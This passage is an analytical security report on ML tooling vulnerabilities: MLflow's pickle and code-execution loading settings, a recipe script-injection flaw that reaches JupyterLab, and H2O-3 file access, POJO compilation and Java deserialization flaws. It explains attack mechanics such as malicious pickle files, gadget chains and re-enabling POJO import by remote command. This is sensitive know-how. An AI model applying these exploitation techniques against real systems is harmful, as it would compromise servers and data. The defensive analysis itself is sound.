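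MLflow's flavor for DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, had the same problem in a more awkward place. *MLflow DSPy Pickle Deserialization Bypass*, a demonstration on Hugging Face, shows that the vulnerability was in the special saving mode MLflow offers for DSPy as the alternative to pickle. In versions up to 3.12.0, the flavor enabled pickle in DSPy's loader without checking MLflow's setting. The demonstration ends with an error warning that pickle files can run arbitrary code, but the attacker's code has already run by then. A user who saw the error could reasonably have concluded that MLflow had stopped the attack.

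The fix moved the check before the loader chooses between its two ways of reading a DSPy model, so the check covers both. The fix was released in version 3.13.0, but the release notes list it only by number in a long paragraph of small fixes (*github mlflow/mlflow v3.13.0*), so an administrator skimming them for security changes would probably have missed it.

MLflow's developers closed several more gaps in the same year:

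| Version | Date in 2026 | Where the problem was | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13.0 | 29 May | Evaluation results stored as pickle files | No check |
| 3.13.0 | 29 May | DSPy flavor | The check did not cover both ways of loading |
| 3.15.0 | 31 July | Statsmodels flavor | No check |
| 3.17.0 | 7 October | Flavor for Paddle, a deep learning library | No check |
| 3.17.0 | 7 October | pt2 archives | No inspection of the pickled parts |
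| 3.18.0 | 4 November | PyTorch flavor | The check came too late |

A PyTorch model can specify the Python module used to unpickle it. MLflow imported that module, which ran any code in it, before checking the setting.

SecureLayer7 attributes the statsmodels flaw to a security control that the developers had not applied to every flavor. Each of MLflow's many loaders needed its own check, which developers had to remember to add when they wrote or revised a flavor. They could fix each omission in a few lines without removing anything for users who allowed pickle. HiddenLayer's advisories of June 2024, by contrast, listed no fixed version, because MLflow's loaders were not then supposed to block pickle files. The statsmodels loader had also opened pickle files for years, but this became a bug with a fixed version only after MLflow added a setting to disallow pickle and the loader did not check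 it.

Administrators who block pickle still need to install updates. If they set the variable to false in April but stayed on version 3.11.1, their installation still has all six of these gaps.

### A second setting for all code in a model

Even a perfect check for pickle would miss models that carry ordinary Python files. In HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report*, published on 8 September 2026, researcher Esteban Tonglet ran code from a loader module packaged with the model. The pickle setting does not block this.

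HiddenLayer traces the flaw, CVE-2026-79721, to MLflow 0.0.1 and lists no fixed version. It rated the severity 8.6 out of 10, this time assuming that the attacker already has a low-privilege account. That assumption suits a company registry better than those behind the 2024 scores.

On 4 November 2026, MLflow 3.18.0 introduced a broader setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`. The release notes do not connect it with HiddenLayer's report, but it does stop the attack when an administrator sets it to false. MLflow then refuses to load:

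- any model through the generic PyFunc loader, because the model names the module that loads it;
- any model in pickle or cloudpickle format;
- any model with a packaged directory of code, since Python could import files from it;
- any model in the Models From Code format, which is a Python script that runs on loading;
- any model in a folder that Python searches for modules, such as the current directory, since a module name in the model's settings could match one of its own files;
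- models for Hugging Face's Transformers library that come with custom code;
- models for LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to documents, if their settings name classes for MLflow to import and construct.

The PyFunc rule affects the most people. It covers `mlflow models serve` and MLflow's Spark integration, so an administrator who wants this protection cannot serve models with MLflow's own command. The generic loader will reject a scikit-learn model in skops format even if it contains no code. The user has to know which library made the model and call `mlflow.sklearn.load_model` instead.

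Refusing all PyFunc models puts a single check ahead of the flavors. HiddenLayer points out that MLflow imports the named module without an allowlist. Allowing only MLflow's own loader modules would be a milder fix, but it would have let the statsmodels attack through, because that attack named one of them. It would also have depended on every allowed flavor having a correct check. The flavors' own loading functions still need separate checks, and in the same release the developers had to add one for LlamaIndex settings.

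The new setting also shows that being "pickle-free" guarantees little. MLflow recommends Models From Code as the alternative to pickle for LangChain and custom Python models. The pickle setting allows this format, but the new setting blocks it. A team that moved its custom models to scripts cannot load them through MLflow when the new setting is false.

Some of the drawbacks appear when users save a model. MLflow can detect which packages a model needs by loading it and recording what it imports. If the setting blocks that load, MLflow logs a warning and records only a default list of packages, so the model may later fail on another machine because a package is missing. Users have to list the packages themselves, along with any code files the model needs, because detecting those files automatically also requires loading the model.

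The variable defaults to true in MLflow. The developers chose this for backward compatibility, because with a default of false, an upgrade would break most stored models that contain pickle files and every deployment that uses the generic loader. The reason is fair, but it means that protection depends on administrators having read about the setting. MLflow's documentation labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

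MLflow's developers have deprecated the pickle variable but have not changed what it blocks. An administrator who set it to false in the spring and upgraded to version 3.18.0 in November is still blocking only pickle and cloudpickle, and has to set the new variable as well to stop an attack like HiddenLayer's.

### The exemption for Databricks

Databricks, which created MLflow, includes it in its commercial data platform. On two parts of that platform, Databricks Runtime and Databricks Model Serving, MLflow skips five of the seven checks whatever the administrator has set, so PyFunc models, pickle files, packaged code, Models From Code and models on Python's search path always load. Even on Databricks, MLflow refuses to load pickled evaluation results if either variable is false.

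According to MLflow, the exemption exists because Databricks keeps models in a managed store that protects them from unauthorized changes, which reduces the risk that a model contains malicious code.

Like a signature on a pickle file, the store ensures that a colleague receives what the author uploaded, but this doesn't help if the model was malicious from the start. The store also doesn't protect files that have left it, as NVD's record of the bug in MLflow's temporary directories shows.

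There may also be a commercial reason, which the documentation does not give. Databricks' customers presumably have many models that depend on the generic loader, and Model Serving would be of little use to them if it refused those models. A Databricks administrator could easily set the variable to false and mistakenly believe that it works. Administrators on Databricks have to rely instead on controlling who can add models and limiting what the serving process can reach.

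### Safer defaults in Datasets and PyTorch

Hugging Face went further than MLflow by removing support for dataset scripts from its Datasets library in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. Since version 2.20.0, users had needed to set a flag to run these scripts.

Removing the feature was easier for datasets than it would be for models. Most datasets are tables or collections of files, so an author can run the script once and publish the result in a plain data format, and nobody else needs the script. A custom model is harder to convert because its code has to run each time somebody uses it.

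PyTorch's `torch.load` function also has an option, `weights_only`, that makes it use the restricted loader, and this has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. About 15 percent of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined contain at least one model that the restricted loader would reject, so many users will at some point see an error and look for a way to turn the protection off.

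A program built on PyTorch can also turn off restricted loading for its users. MLflow does this because a PyTorch model it has saved with pickle is a complete Python object, which the restricted loader rejects. MLflow 3.12.0 still used unrestricted loading by default for these models, more than a year after PyTorch made restricted loading its default. Users who loaded such a model through MLflow therefore did not get the protection they may have expected from PyTorch.

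The restricted loader has had bugs too. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even when the user had turned on `weights_only` (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixed this flaw, but others were found later. MLflow now requires PyTorch 2.10 or later for loading pt2 models when model code is blocked, because the restricted loaders in older versions have known vulnerabilities. On an older version, MLflow raises an error with instructions to upgrade.

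Tools are slow to adopt stricter defaults partly because these would block many public models. By Kellas and colleagues' count, a tool that refused pickle outright in March 2025 would have lost access to about a fifth of the popular Hugging Face repositories. Refusing models that require custom code would block far fewer, but users of those models have no other version to use.

### Bugs in formats without code

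JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) argues that people place too much trust in formats that are not supposed to run code. One of its two examples is TorchScript, a format in which the model is itself a small program. JFrog found that this program could call PyTorch's function for saving files, even with `weights_only` turned on. The model's author chooses where the file goes, so the model can overwrite any file that the user's account can write to.

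The model overwrites files when the victim gives it input, not when they load it. The option did not help because it limits only the objects that PyTorch rebuilds from the file, not what the loaded model does. Users could hardly be expected to know that from the option's name. The attacker can write only pickle files, because the saving function produces nothing else. They could still destroy a database or a system file by overwriting it. To run code, they would have to know the location of a pickle file that another program on the machine will load later, and overwrite that file.

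JFrog's other example is MLeap, a library for running models from Spark and TensorFlow in other environments. MLeap accepts TensorFlow models as zip archives and unpacks them when the user first runs the model. Each file in a zip archive has a path, in which "../" means the folder above. MLeap did not check for such paths, so an archive could write files outside the intended folder and overwrite existing ones (CVE-2023-5245). This is an ordinary coding mistake that also occurs in software unrelated to machine learning, and a patch can reject such paths without affecting legitimate models.

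The skops changelog records several mistakes of a third kind, in which the check on a file's contents was incomplete. Before version 0.15, a file containing a NumPy random number generator could name a function in NumPy's random module, and skops would call it. The tool for listing untrusted types did not flag such a file. A second bug was in `skops update`, a command that converts old files to the current format. It trusted every type that a file declared, so converting a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The command now refuses types outside the default list unless the user approves them.

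Skops also has to handle old files, so each file has a protocol number that determines which versions of the loaders check and rebuild its contents. If the developers fixed a check only in the newest loader, an attacker could give a malicious file an older number so that skops would use a loader without the fix. The developers' notes now require them to copy such fixes to all older versions.

JFrog concludes from its two examples that users should never load untrusted models, even in Safetensors or another apparently safe format. This advice is stricter than the evidence supports. Neither bug was in Safetensors, and TorchScript was a poor candidate for a safe format because its files contain programs. The advice would also be hard to follow for data scientists whose job includes trying models published by strangers. They can reduce the risk considerably by choosing Safetensors where it is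 available and keeping the library that reads it up to date. An attacker then has to find an unpatched bug in that library, whereas an attack through a pickle file loaded without restrictions requires no bug.

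## MLflow recipes and Jupyter notebooks

MLflow users could download whole training pipelines, called recipes, as well as models and datasets. MLflow did not filter text from a recipe's settings file, and JFrog used this flaw, CVE-2024-27132, to run code in JupyterLab. MLflow's developers patched the flaw, but JupyterLab's developers still consider it correct behavior for a script in a user's own output to control the notebook.

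### What a recipe contains

Most machine learning projects need similar code for loading data, splitting it, training a model and testing the result. MLflow offered templates with much of this code already written, one for regression (predicting a number) and one for classification (predicting a category). A user copied a template from a public repository, filled in the blanks and ran it. The template was a directory with a fixed layout:

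- `recipe.yaml` contains the main settings, such as which column of the data to predict and how large an error is acceptable.
- `steps` contains Python files for the stages of the pipeline, such as `ingest.py` and `train.py`.
- `profiles` contains extra settings for particular people or environments, which may include the address of a model registry and the credentials for it.
- `requirements.txt` lists the Python packages that the user has to install.
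- `tests` contains Python code for testing the steps.

YAML is a plain text format for settings, in which a typical line gives a name and a value. Some values in `recipe.yaml` name Python functions. In the regression template, the line `transformer_method: transformer_fn` makes MLflow call `transformer_fn`, which is defined in `steps/transform.py`.

The user runs the recipe from its directory, with either the command `mlflow recipes run` or a line of Python. MLflow then shows a step card, a small web page with the results of the last step, such as charts of the dataset or measures of the model's performance. Each template came with a Jupyter notebook for running the recipe and viewing these cards, so Jupyter was a normal place to use recipes.

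### From a column name to a script

CVE-2024-27132 starts with `target_col`, the setting that names the column to predict. JFrog demonstrated the flaw on one of MLflow's own examples, which sorts wines into red and white using a column called `is_red`. The researchers replaced that name with a short script inside HTML tags. Their attack then goes through five steps:

1. The victim runs the recipe in a notebook, and MLflow looks in the dataset for a column with the attacker's name.
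2. There is no such column, so MLflow raises an error whose message includes the name.
3. MLflow passes the error to `FailureCard`, a class that makes the step card for a failed step.
4. `FailureCard` inserts the error text into the card's HTML without changing it.
5. JupyterLab displays the card, and the victim's browser finds the script tags and runs the script.

The attack depends on the recipe failing, so the attacker doesn't need to write a working pipeline. A victim who sees an error about a missing column will probably assume the recipe needs adjusting.

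Developers usually fix this kind of mistake by escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays as text. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in pull request 10873, and GitLab lists 2.10.0 as the first safe version. JFrog's *MLflow untrusted recipe XSS* (2024), which credits the discovery to Uriya Yavnieli, gives 2.9.2 as the last affected version and lists no workaround for users who could not upgrade.

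Yavnieli also found a related flaw, CVE-2024-27133, in the same versions. According to JFrog's *MLflow untrusted dataset XSS* (2024), MLflow did not filter the fields of a dataset's table either. An attack could therefore work even if the victim ran a recipe they had written themselves, as long as the data came from the attacker. JFrog rated both flaws as high severity, but the dataset flaw is arguably worse because companies often train models on text that outsiders typed into a form, and the people who supply data usually have no permission to change the pipeline.

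### Scores of 7.5 and 9.6

Public databases give two different severity scores for CVE-2024-27132. Vulners' *CVE-2024-27132* (2024) lists a score of 7.5 out of 10 from JFrog, which assigned the CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2024-27132* (2024), an entry imported from the National Vulnerability Database, lists 9.6. Both scores assume that the attack comes over a network, needs no account, requires some action by the victim, and does serious damage if it succeeds.

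The scores differ on the attack's complexity and how far the damage spreads. JFrog rated the attack as complex, which in this scoring system means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and judged that the damage stays within the vulnerable system. The higher score is based on a simple attack whose damage spreads to another system. Changing only the complexity rating would raise JFrog's score to 8.8, and the assumption about spreading accounts for the rest of the difference.

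The attack could be called complex because it runs Python only if the victim uses Jupyter. However, MLflow supplied a Jupyter notebook with each template, so an attacker could reasonably expect victims to use one. It is harder to tell whether the attack spreads beyond MLflow. The flaw is in MLflow, but the script runs in the browser and the Python runs on the Jupyter server. On a laptop, all three run in one person's account, but in a company the Jupyter server may be a separate machine that many people share.

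Neither score is a forecast. Vulners also shows an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw, and it rounds to zero.

### Which output Jupyter trusts

A script in a web page can usually affect only that page and the user's account on the site. JFrog found that a script in JupyterLab can also run Python. JFrog's script did this by imitating clicks on the toolbar buttons that insert a cell and run it.

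According to JupyterLab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the developers do not let scripts in output use JupyterLab's programming interface, because notebooks that relied on it would be hard to support in other programs. JFrog's script avoided this restriction by using the same buttons as a person. A Jupyter server requires a secret token by default, but the script did not need to log in because the victim already had.

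"The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," according to Jupyter's security documentation. The developers don't want to limit what a notebook can do once a user chooses to run it, but they do want to prevent code from running merely because a user has opened someone else's notebook. This could happen because a notebook file stores the output of its cells, which may contain scripts.

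Jupyter therefore decides whether to trust output using a test that its documentation words as "Did the current user do this?" It trusts all output from the current session. When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from the contents and a secret key, and stores the signature in a database that only this user can write to. When the user later opens a notebook, Jupyter checks for a matching signature, and if there is none, it removes anything dangerous from the HTML and does not run the scripts.

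Jupyter trusts the failure card from a malicious recipe because the victim ran the recipe, so the script in the column name runs. If the victim saves the notebook and sends it to a colleague, Jupyter will block the script on the colleague's machine, where the signature is missing. Jupyter checks who ran the code, but in this attack someone else wrote part of the output. Jupyter receives the card as a web page and can't distinguish the column name from the rest of the HTML. MLflow was the last program that could distinguish them, so its developers had to fix the vulnerability.

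Jupyter's documentation still has this rule for a user's own output. The changes since 2024 mostly concern output that Jupyter was already supposed to block. A button in a JupyterLab document can name a JupyterLab command, which runs when the user clicks the button. According to OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026), published in May, the filter for untrusted HTML let these buttons through. An attacker could send someone a notebook with a disguised button in its saved output, and a single click could run code or delete files, even if the victim had not run any cell.

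JupyterLab 4.5.7 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-42557, and added a setting that turns command buttons off. The same version also fixed a flaw that let an attacker steal a user's login token with one click, according to Jupyter's *Security releases*. Both flaws broke Jupyter's promise about other people's notebooks, so the developers could fix them without changing what users' own code may do.

Researchers also kept finding new ways to get a script into the page. In June 2026, Amazon's security team reported that an extension for viewing file history displayed file names without filtering them, so a file name could contain a script (GitLab's *CVE-2026-54527*, 2026). A month later, GitLab's *GHSA-gx64-gj6p-pc4c* (2026) described a similar flaw in JupyterLab's image viewer, which ran a script when a user opened a malicious image in a new tab. Both flaws could lead to code execution on the server.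 In 2024, JFrog had advised treating any cross-site scripting flaw in a machine learning library as possible code execution, because data scientists may use the library in a notebook. These cases suggest extending that advice to JupyterLab's own extensions and viewers.

### Putting output in a separate frame

JFrog called JupyterLab's handling of output inherent, but other notebook programs handle it differently. Kyle Kelley, a former Jupyter maintainer who now works on a notebook called nteract, explains in *Securing Notebooks* that nteract shows each output in an iframe, a web page embedded in another page. The browser treats this iframe as if it came from an unrelated website, so a script inside it cannot read or change the notebook around it.

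Kelley demonstrates the difference with an output that colors everything on its page olive. In nteract only the output changes color, while in JupyterLab the menu bar and sidebar do too. Kelley has a product to promote, but anyone can repeat this test. As far as Kelley knows, Google's Colab is the only other notebook that keeps a malicious output from breaking out.

Interactive outputs, such as a slider that changes a chart, make isolation harder because they must exchange data with the running Python program. In nteract, the iframe sends messages to the notebook, which checks them before passing them on. JupyterLab's developers would have to build something similar or lose interactive outputs, which many data scientists use.

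Putting outputs in iframes can also slow a notebook down. In a mailing list discussion, *A modest proposal*, a developer of the notebook service CoCalc warned that Colab copes badly with 500 visible outputs because the browser has to create 500 iframes. To save work, JupyterLab 4 displays only the cells a user needs to see, and according to its FAQ, an iframe resets when the user scrolls away and back. Users can change a setting to prevent this, but long notebooks then become slower. The weakness therefore comes from JupyterLab's design, and its developers could remove it, though JupyterLab would become somewhat slower and less convenient.

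JFrog's own remedy is XSSGuard, a free extension for JupyterLab 4.0 or later. According to PyPI's *jupyterlab-xssguard*, it puts the HTML output of each code cell in an iframe that cannot access the page around it. A malicious recipe's script may still run inside the iframe, but it can't access the toolbar buttons.

The PyPI page also warns that the extension is "still experimental, not for production use". JFrog's August 2024 post did not repeat this warning when it recommended XSSGuard to organizations that use Jupyter. The warning is also missing from a later copy of the description on Socket, a site that checks software packages. However, Safety's *Jupyterlab-xssguard* lists only one further release by 2025, with "minor changes", which is little evidence that the extension had become ready for production.

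XSSGuard also covers only the output of code cells. It would probably not have stopped the attacks through file names or images, because JupyterLab displays those elsewhere. It does not restrict the Python that a user chooses to run either, and a recipe contains a lot of Python.

### What running a stranger's recipe allows

An MLflow recipe is a directory that includes Python files for its steps, so anyone who runs an untrusted recipe also runs its Python code, whether they use a notebook or the command line. JFrog described recipes as such directories in December 2024, and MLflow's documentation supports that description. In August, JFrog had written that a recipe is "just a YAML file" and that YAML is inherently safe, so even an untrusted recipe should cause no harm.

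An attacker who supplies the whole directory doesn't need the column name trick, because they can put their code in `steps/train.py`. This weakens JFrog's two example attack scenarios, a recipe from an untrusted source and a trusted recipe that somebody altered during an insecure download. In both cases the attacker could normally change the Python files as well.

The settings files are a possible security risk too. `recipe.yaml` names functions for MLflow to call and contains placeholders, which MLflow fills in from a profile using the Jinja2 template language. A profile can also set the address of the tracking server, so a malicious one could send a company's models and results to an outsider's server without containing any code.

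CVE-2024-27132 was a real flaw because an attacker may control only part of a recipe. A company might let analysts change the YAML settings but not the Python step files, or a reviewer might read the step files carefully and skim the YAML. Someone who could edit only the settings could use the flaw to run Python on the machine of anyone who ran the recipe. CVE-2024-27133 allowed the same attack by someone who could only add data.

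| What the attacker controls | Result in MLflow 2.9.2 and earlier | Result after the patches |
|---|---|---|
| A field in the dataset | A script runs in the notebook and can run Python | The script does not run |
| The column name in `recipe.yaml` | A script runs in the notebook and can run Python | The script does not run |
| A Python file in `steps` | The attacker's Python runs | The attacker's Python runs |

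The two CVEs for recipes and project files in HiddenLayer's June 2024 report mostly concern attackers who can supply code. CVE-2024-37060 involves step cards, which MLflow can save as pickle files. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Load on Recipe Run Leading to Code Execution* (2024) explains that `BaseCard.load` opens these files with Python's ordinary pickle loader, so a malicious card can run code. HiddenLayer scored the vulnerability 8.8 and traced it to version 1.27.0.

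In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the attacker supplies a malicious card, a Python script that calls `BaseCard.load` on the card, and an `MLproject` file. `MLproject` is the settings file of an MLflow Project, another way to package code so that other people can run it. It lists the packages the code needs and one or more commands. When the victim types `mlflow run`, MLflow runs the command in the file, which in this case starts the attacker's script.

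The attacker's Python script is already running on the victim's machine when MLflow opens the pickle file, and it could do the same damage directly. The demonstration therefore shows that the loader is unsafe, but not that it gives this attacker any new capability. The loader would matter more if an attacker could replace a card that MLflow opens on its own. By default, MLflow keeps the results of earlier steps in the user's home folder, not in the recipe directory. If MLflow stores cards there too, downloading a recipe would not replace them, but another program with access to that folder could.

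In CVE-2024-37061, an attacker puts a harmful command in an `MLproject` file, and MLflow runs it when the victim runs the project. The attack needs no recipe or pickle file. `mlflow run` is meant to run such commands, so this is an inherent vulnerability by JFrog's definition, even though it has a CVE. Escaping the text would not help, because MLflow is supposed to treat it as a command. Users can read the file before running the project, but they also have to read every script that the command starts.

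### The removal of recipes

MLflow's developers deprecated recipes during the version 2 series and removed them in version 3.0, released in June 2025. According to MLflow's list of breaking changes, they wanted to concentrate on core functions and "more modern machine learning workflows". They did not give security as a reason.

Removing recipes from MLflow achieved what the patches could not, because it deleted the failure card, the pickle loader for step cards and the feature that ran a recipe's Python files. The developers did not have to decide which parts of a recipe were safe, and administrators did not have to remember to change a setting. Few features can be removed like this. MLflow would have little purpose without model loading, whereas recipe users could write the same pipeline in ordinary Python and still log their models to MLflow.

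People who stay on version 2 still have the feature and may get poor advice from vulnerability databases. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2024-37060* (2024) still listed no solution and gave affected versions only up to 2.13.1. That was probably the newest release when GitLab wrote the entry, since the entry mentions no fix. An administrator could reasonably conclude that version 2.14 is safe, or that upgrading to version 3 would not help, but both conclusions are doubtful.

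In its migration advice, MLflow suggests that former recipe users consider MLflow Projects, which run whatever command the `MLproject` file contains. A team that switches and downloads projects from strangers faces the same danger as before recipes were removed, and has to inspect the code or run it in isolation.

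## H2O-3, a server that compiles and loads what users send it

H2O-3 is an open-source Java program from H2O.ai for building models from tables of data. It runs as a server and opens the models, file paths and database addresses that users send it over the network. This puts the server at risk, whereas a malicious recipe runs on the victim's own machine. Many people use it for AutoML, in which the server trains many kinds of model on a dataset and ranks them, so the user doesn't have to choose an algorithm. In 2023, huntr's *H2O Exposes Entire Filesystem* put H2O-3's downloads at more than 500,000 a month.

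A user starts H2O-3 by running `h2o.jar` or by calling `h2o.init()` in Python or R. Either method starts a server with a web interface, H2O Flow, and a REST API, which is a set of web addresses that programs can send commands to. Both use port 54321. Several servers can form a cluster and share data in memory.

### A server for one trusted user

H2O.ai sets out its threat model, meaning its assumptions about attackers and surroundings, in a documentation page called *Security*. The company assumes that the cluster runs in a secure data center, that only the person who starts it uses it, and that nobody will try to overload the server. Anyone who logs in has full access, because H2O-3 can check who a user is but cannot give users different permissions.

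These assumptions make sense on Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data on many machines. Each user starts their own H2O-3 cluster as a Hadoop job, which runs with that user's permissions, so they can't read anything through H2O-3 that they couldn't already read. On an ordinary computer, the operating system similarly limits the server to the files its owner's account can open, so the owner gains no extra access by misusing it.

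H2O.ai assumes that only the person who started the cluster can use it, but this is true only if that person turns on a login method such as Kerberos, LDAP or a password file. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the port can use the cluster. SonicWall's *H2O-3 Unauthenticated RCE via PostgreSQL JDBC socketFactory*, written about a 2026 vulnerability, reports that by default H2O-3 still accepted connections on every network interface without a password.

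H2O.ai's threat model assumes a single user, but the sample password file in its documentation contains two usernames. If a team shares a cluster, everyone who logs in can act with the permissions of whoever started it.

### Reading and writing the server's files

huntr, a site that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software, found in 2023 that a remote user could list the folders on an H2O-3 server, read its files and overwrite them. The researchers tested version 3.42.0.1 and needed no exploit. Flow suggests file names while a user types a path, loads datasets from the disk and saves tables back to it, and an attacker could use the same functions.

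This gives an attacker access to any file that the account running H2O-3 can open, though the researchers described it as any file on the system. On a data scientist's laptop, those files include most of what an attacker would want. In one of the researchers' scenarios, an engineer starts H2O-3 on a work laptop, and an intern elsewhere in the company opens a malicious attachment. The attacker uses the intern's computer to search the office network for web pages, finds Flow, and downloads the engineer's cloud access keys.

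The researchers found several login methods for H2O-3 where they had expected a warning to use it only on one's own machine, and concluded that H2O.ai meant the server for many users. Starting `h2o.jar` with the option `-ip 127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself, did not block access from the rest of the network. The only safe way they found to start the server was to call `h2o.init()` from Python or R and keep its default of local connections. A separate option, `web_ip`, controls which address the web interface listens on, and H2O.ai later added a startup warning that appears when it is not set.

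By huntr's account, H2O.ai did not answer several messages over months. After the article came out, the company replied to its customers on 10 August 2023 in *H2O-3 Incident Communication for INC-4782* (2023). It said the default configuration was meant to make installation easy and pointed to its published security guidelines. It promised to make those guidelines more prominent and to change the product to make secure setup simpler, but it did not promise to make the secure setup the default.

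H2O.ai then added a security disclaimer to its download page, and version 3.46.0.1 introduced an option that limits which files H2O-3 may read and write. The company announced the option in *H2O Release 3.46* as its response to CVE-2023-6038 and CVE-2023-6569. In the same post, it wrote that H2O "should always be deployed behind firewalls and in protected clusters" and complained that many vulnerability reports assume no protection. The complaint is accurate, but new users who followed the quickstart guide got an unprotected server.

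A patch could not remove all file access, because users need to load datasets from the disk. The filter is a sensible compromise for an administrator who knows which folders the server needs, but it has to cover all of the many functions that access the disk. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Ai.h2o/H2o-Core package* lists three such functions in version 3.46.0. Two of them, which export models or their details, could overwrite files anywhere on the server, and the third could encrypt any file with a key the attacker chooses, as ransomware does.

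One of these file-writing flaws also leads to code execution. In 2023 the huntr researchers suspected that an attacker might overwrite an SSH key, which controls remote logins, or plant a program on the disk, but they could write only CSV tables, which do not work as keys or programs. According to GitLab's entry for CVE-2024-5986, an attacker can get around this by supplying text as the header of an empty table and exporting the table over a private SSH key or a script.

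### Models as Java source code

H2O-3 stores models in three formats:

- A POJO ("plain old Java object") is a file of Java source code that calculates the model's predictions. Programmers can compile it into their own applications.
- A MOJO ("model object, optimized") is a zip archive that contains the model's weights and a description of the model.
- A binary model uses Iced, H2O-3's own format for sending Java objects between the machines in a cluster.

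The huntr researchers thought a MOJO was an unlikely place to hide code, since it consists mostly of numbers and settings, but they easily added a command to a POJO. The command ran before each prediction and left the predictions unchanged. Converting the POJO to a MOJO removed it. The researchers believed that users could not upload POJOs to an H2O-3 server, so they described an attack in which someone emails the POJO to an engineer.

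The researchers were wrong about uploading. H2O.ai's release notes, which Safety's *H2o* reproduces, show that version 3.38.0.1 extended the function `upload_mojo` to accept POJOs in September 2022, months before the article. The function's name still referred only to MOJOs, which may be why the researchers overlooked the change.

On 16 November 2023, Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution via Source POJO Model Import* described the attack that this made possible, CVE-2023-6016. The attacker puts a malicious POJO on a web server and enters its address in Flow. H2O-3 downloads the source code, compiles it and runs it with all the permissions of the server process. Intruder's *CVE-2023-6016* lists two severity scores, 9.8 and the maximum of 10. The higher one applies if the damage spreads beyond H2O-3 itself.

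Since version 3.46.0.1, H2O-3 has refused to import POJOs unless someone sets a Java property, a named value that a running Java program can look up. Filtering the files would not have fixed the vulnerability, because a POJO is a program and H2O-3 cannot reliably tell code that calculates a prediction from code that steals a password. MLflow's comparable setting, by contrast, allows code unless an administrator forbids it. Blocking by default was probably easier for H2O.ai, because many people who wanted to load a model into the server could use a MOJO instead.

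The new default protects only the server. An engineer who receives a POJO by email and compiles it on a laptop still runs whatever code it contains.

### A command that turned POJO import back on

On 22 April 2026, somebody using the name vulnplusbot told VulDB, a vulnerability database, about a way around the new default. H2O-3's users send many commands in a small language called Rapids. The Rapids command `setproperty` changes Java properties on the server, including the one that turns on POJO import. According to VulDB's *H2O-3 latest pre-auth logic flaw* (2026), an attacker without a login can therefore turn on POJO import and then upload a malicious POJO for the server to compile.

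VulDB accepted the report on 16 May, and the flaw became CVE-2026-8752. *CVE-2026-8752* (2026), a record dated the next day from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a medium score of 5.5 on the newest version of the severity scale and 5.3 on the previous one. Those scores suit a flaw that lets a stranger change a setting, but they look too low for the full attack in VulDB's description, which ends with the attacker's code running on the server.

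Administrators will have trouble telling whether they are affected, because the version number in the record can't be compared with H2O.ai's release numbers. The record covers H2O-3 "up to 7402", but releases have numbers like 3.46.0.10. DevGuard's *CVE-2026-8752* (2026) lists affected versions with names such as `gha-master-7444`, so 7402 is probably the number of an automatic build of the source code.

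No vulnerability database listed a fix by early summer. Snyk's *Incorrect Privilege Assignment Affecting ai.h2o:h2o-core package, versions [0,]* (2026), published on 10 June, rates the flaw as high severity and lists every version as vulnerable. H2O.ai has since named 3.46.0.11 as its current stable release, but a higher version number alone is not evidence of a fix. Until H2O.ai's release notes mention this CVE, administrators should assume that anyone who can send Rapids commands can turn on POJO import.

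Unlike POJO import itself, this flaw calls for an ordinary patch, because hardly anyone needs to change a server's security settings by remote command. H2O.ai could make `setproperty` refuse that one property, or have the server read it once at startup and ignore later changes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1444* (2026) describes an earlier case in which another Rapids command, `run_tool`, gave users access to H2O-3's internal tools, including one that an attacker could use to shut the server down and write large files to any folder.

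H2O.ai did not respond to the report of CVE-2026-8752, according to the CVE record, although the company promises an answer within 48 hours in its *Security Policy*. SonicWall writes, however, that researchers worked with H2O.ai's engineers on another 2026 flaw and that the engineers released a fix.

### Java objects inside Iced models

The huntr researchers thought Iced was the most likely route to code execution, because attackers had often exploited the way Java rebuilds stored objects. They tried to plant code in a binary model but did not succeed in the time they had. Ori Hollander of JFrog found a way the following year, and JFrog's *H2O Model Deserialization RCE* (2024) announced it on 21 July 2024 as CVE-2024-6960.

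A binary model includes its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees. H2O-3 stores them as a map of names and values. When someone imports the model, H2O-3 passes part of the file to `ObjectInputStream`, Java's standard tool for rebuilding objects. As with pickle, the tool creates objects of whatever classes the file specifies.

Unlike a pickle file, a Java file of this kind cannot name a function to call, so the attacker has to work with the classes already installed on the server. Some classes run code while Java rebuilds their objects, for example to sort a list or fill in a missing value. By nesting such objects, an attacker can make one harmless step trigger the next until the last one runs a command. Security researchers call this a gadget chain, and free tools generate chains for common Java libraries. The attack starts when a user chooses "Import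 Model" in Flow or calls the equivalent function.

JFrog points out that H2O-3 had no allowlist, a list of the classes it would accept. An allowlist would fix this vulnerability, because a table of hyperparameters should need only numbers, text and a few kinds of container. Legitimate models would still load, but a gadget chain would fail at its first unexpected class. *Serialization Filtering*, part of Java's documentation, describes a built-in filter that can check each class before Java rebuilds the object and limit what it accepts to "a context-appropriate set of classes".

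The Iced format could be fixed by no longer letting it store arbitrary objects. Users would lose nothing, because its purpose is to store H2O-3's own objects. JFrog holds that a known unsafe format needs no CVE because there is nothing to fix, so that reasoning doesn't apply to Iced.

H2O.ai does not seem to have made the change. JFrog listed no mitigation, and Kodem's *CVE-2024-6960* lists versions up to 3.46.0.4 as affected but does not list a fixed version. That upper limit may only reflect the newest release when the record was written. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8751* (2026) described a deserialization flaw in `importBinaryModel`, the function that loads binary models, and again noted that H2O.ai had not replied. This is probably the same weakness or a closely related one.

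### Database addresses that load code

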